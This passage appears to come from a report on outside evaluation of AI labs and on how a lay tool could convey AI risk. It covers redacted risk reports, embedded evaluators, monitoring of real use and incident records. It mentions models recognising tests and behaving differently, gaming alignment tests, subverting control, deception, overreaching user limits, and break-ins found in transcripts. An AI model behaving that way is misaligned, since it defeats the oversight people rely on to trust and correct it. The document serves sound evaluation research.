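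The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view. The review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

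In May, METR (2026) had similarly agreed with an earlier claim that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative.

By November, METR had much more access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe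 what was missing.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. These are serious reasons, but an outsider can't tell which of them explains a particular redaction. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She points out that even for published alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

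### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release, by which time it may already have caused harm inside the company. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and a test of the model alone doesn't show these. The third problem Apollo lists is evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise it is being tested and behave differently.

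*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic, which can't veto their publications. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November.

| Evaluators | What they examine | What limits the public's view |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
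| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, tests and internal use | Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
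| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that talking to staff matters because it reveals things an evaluator didn't think to ask about.

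OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. Assessors can request conversations with more employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from asking Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rules help readers see where evidence is missing, though they don't supply it.

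Another problem is whether evaluators are independent of the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed such ties itself, and its repeated criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that they haven't silenced it. Still, an evaluator whose access a company can withdraw is in a weaker position than a bank inspector. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), says access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

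Most of this work concerns deception, loss of control and other large-scale risks. Hospitals and regulators may eventually learn a good deal about a supplier from it, but parents won't be able to use it to find out whether a homework app does the homework for the child.

### Remedies, and what a lay tool could show

Testing the finished product narrows the gap between tests and use. KORA and Common Sense Media already do this through ordinary accounts, without needing the company's permission, so their results include the effects of the app's system prompt, filters and settings. But the conversations are still staged, and the tests need repeating after every major update. A lay tool could easily display the essentials, such as "This app had no failures in 300 test conversations on December 3. Up to 1 in 100 conversations could still fail." If an LLM scored the conversations, the tool should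 also give that LLM's error rate.

Monitoring real use requires no staged conversations. Zhang chose real sessions partly to avoid evaluation awareness, and these sessions also reflect users' own habits and requests. When the measured rate is only 2%, a judge's false alarms could easily outnumber the real cases, but Zhang's results are somewhat reassuring. If the judge had wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless sessions, it would have flagged about 37 of the 3,671 Transluce sessions it checked for weakened oversight, and the rate would not have rounded to 0.0%. The public sessions may have been harder to judge, however.

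The drawbacks are that harm may happen before anyone counts it, conversations are private, and usually only the company has the logs. Many businesses hardly look at theirs. Helmer and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of small and medium-sized German companies, most of which relied on users to notice and report an AI system's errors. This works badly for a chatbot because its wrong answers can look just like its right ones.

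Even a determined search can miss cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. It discovered the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had overlooked, then widened the search to about 481 million. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. A lay tool could show a rate from real use, such as "about 2 in 100 sessions", provided it also showed who counted, in which sessions and when.

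Incident records are easier to understand than rates. A June progress report by METR (2026) charts incidents by deceptiveness and overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded the user's limits). Readers can click on an incident for details. A buyer with no training could use such a chart to learn what kinds of failure to guard against.

A lay user can't judge from a list of incidents how likely such incidents are. Anthropic's wide search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, while the institute's test of Mythos 5 produced nine in 43 runs, and neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary customers. A company that searches thoroughly will also have a longer list than one that doesn't search at all. A lay tool that lists incidents should therefore show how many sessions were examined, and should never present an empty list as a good grade.

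Examining a model's internals could in principle be the most direct way to address evaluation awareness, because it could show whether the model processes a test differently from a real conversation even when its answers look the same. Goodfire, in its work at OpenAI, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic study models at this level. But specialists have to interpret the findings, and there seems to be no settled measure that a label could show as a number. For now, a lay tool could report only that a named outside team had examined the model's internals, what the team concluded, and which parts of the model the developer withheld from it.
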